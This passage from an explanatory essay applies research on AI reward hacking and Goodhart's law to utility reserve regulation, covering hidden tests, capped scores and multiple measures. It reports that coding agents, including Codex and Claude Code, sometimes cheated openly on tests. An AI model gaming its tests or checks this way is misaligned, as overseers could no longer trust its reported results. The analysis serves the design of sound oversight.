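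*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found the same behavior in commercial products. It gave coding agents problems in a setting where cheating was easy, and both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code sometimes cheated openly. Because of that setting, the result shows that such agents will sometimes cheat when they have the chance, but it is weaker evidence of how often a grid's planning system would.

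The evidence is mixed on whether more capable systems cheat more. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that they do, because a score reduces many qualities to one number. A working generator and a broken one with the same certificate get the same score, and a more capable system is more likely to find the cheaper of the two. *SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend in long programming tasks. Nearly all the models did very well on tests they could see. On hidden tests, the stronger models lost less of their score, though even the best lost some. Stronger models are better at doing the real work, so they have less need to cheat. This is less reassuring for reserves, because a planner that is able to maintain a backup generator still saves money each year by not maintaining it.

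*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) suggests watching for a score that rises while an independent measure of performance falls. A utility regulator could check for this by comparing SAIDI with and without major events. However, one hurricane can produce the same pattern at a well-run company, and the regulator might need decades of data to tell the difference. The paper also notes that performance may not fall at all if the flaw was present from the start.

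As El-Mhamdi and Hoang found, a flawed score does the most harm when very large errors are common. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as true value *V* plus an error *X*. If *X* is independent of *V* and has a much heavier tail, meaning that enormous errors are far more common than enormous true values, then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} E[V \mid X + V \ge t] = E[V]$$

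When the errors in a score have heavy tails, choosing only the options with extremely high scores can give no better results than choosing at random. When errors are independent and have light tails, true value can keep rising with the score. Suppose an auditor rates thousands of backup plants for quality. If the errors are small and normally distributed, the top-rated plant is probably good. But if one record in a thousand credits a plant with equipment it doesn't have, the top-rated plants are mostly those with false records.

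Kwa and colleagues tested two of the models that developers use to score language models' answers and found that their errors were probably of the safer kind. They note that capping the score also prevents the worst case. A regulator could likewise stop giving credit above a certain rating, but it would then not reward exceptional protection.

How far records are falsified probably depends on true quality, because the owner of a neglected plant has the most to hide. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* analyzes an example in which large errors go with low true values. In that example, the true value falls to its minimum as the score rises without limit. It falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, so rare, enormous errors are not the only danger.

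### Defences and how firms can get around them

The most direct defence is to test the reserve by running it without warning. If the owner of the backup plant must return her yearly $4 million when it fails a test, neglect becomes unprofitable once the chance of a test exceeds one-half each year. If she must return three years' payments, the threshold falls to one-sixth. Running a 100 MW plant for four hours might use only $20,000 of fuel, but cutting a hospital's power to test its generators could endanger patients. An owner can also maintain only what the test covers, so a plant that starts on a mild October morning may still freeze in January.

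Penalties for failure in real emergencies are tied to exactly the loss that matters, but for an event that comes once in twenty years, the penalty would have to exceed $40 million to outweigh the $2 million a year the owner saves. If her stake in the plant is only $15 million, she can lose no more than that, or an average of $0.75 million a year. A regulator could require the $40 million as a deposit, but if tying up the money costs her 3% a year, she will want another $1.2 million a year for providing the reserve. Owners can also contest the penalties afterward, as they did after Winter Storm Elliott.

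Using several measures reduces the effect of each one's errors. If four measures have independent errors of equal size, their average has an error half as large. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains an AI system against a set of plausible scores, all reasonably close to the true goal. A regulator could similarly pay a plant according to the lowest of its ratings for fuel, staff and cold protection. This requires more inspections, and it fails if all the ratings rely on the owner's records. Work that no measure covers may get even less attention than before.

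Regulators can also change the scenario each year and reveal it only after companies have submitted their plans. The hidden tests in *SpecBench* worked this way and exposed weaknesses that the visible tests had missed. In *EvilGenie*, hidden tests added little because a language model judge already caught the clear cases. Experts need time to write new scenarios, and a company's score may fall only because this year's scenario is harder. The regulator's choices can also become predictable. If it has chosen ten storms and no droughts, a planner trained on those ten years will store plenty of winter fuel and let the reservoir run low.
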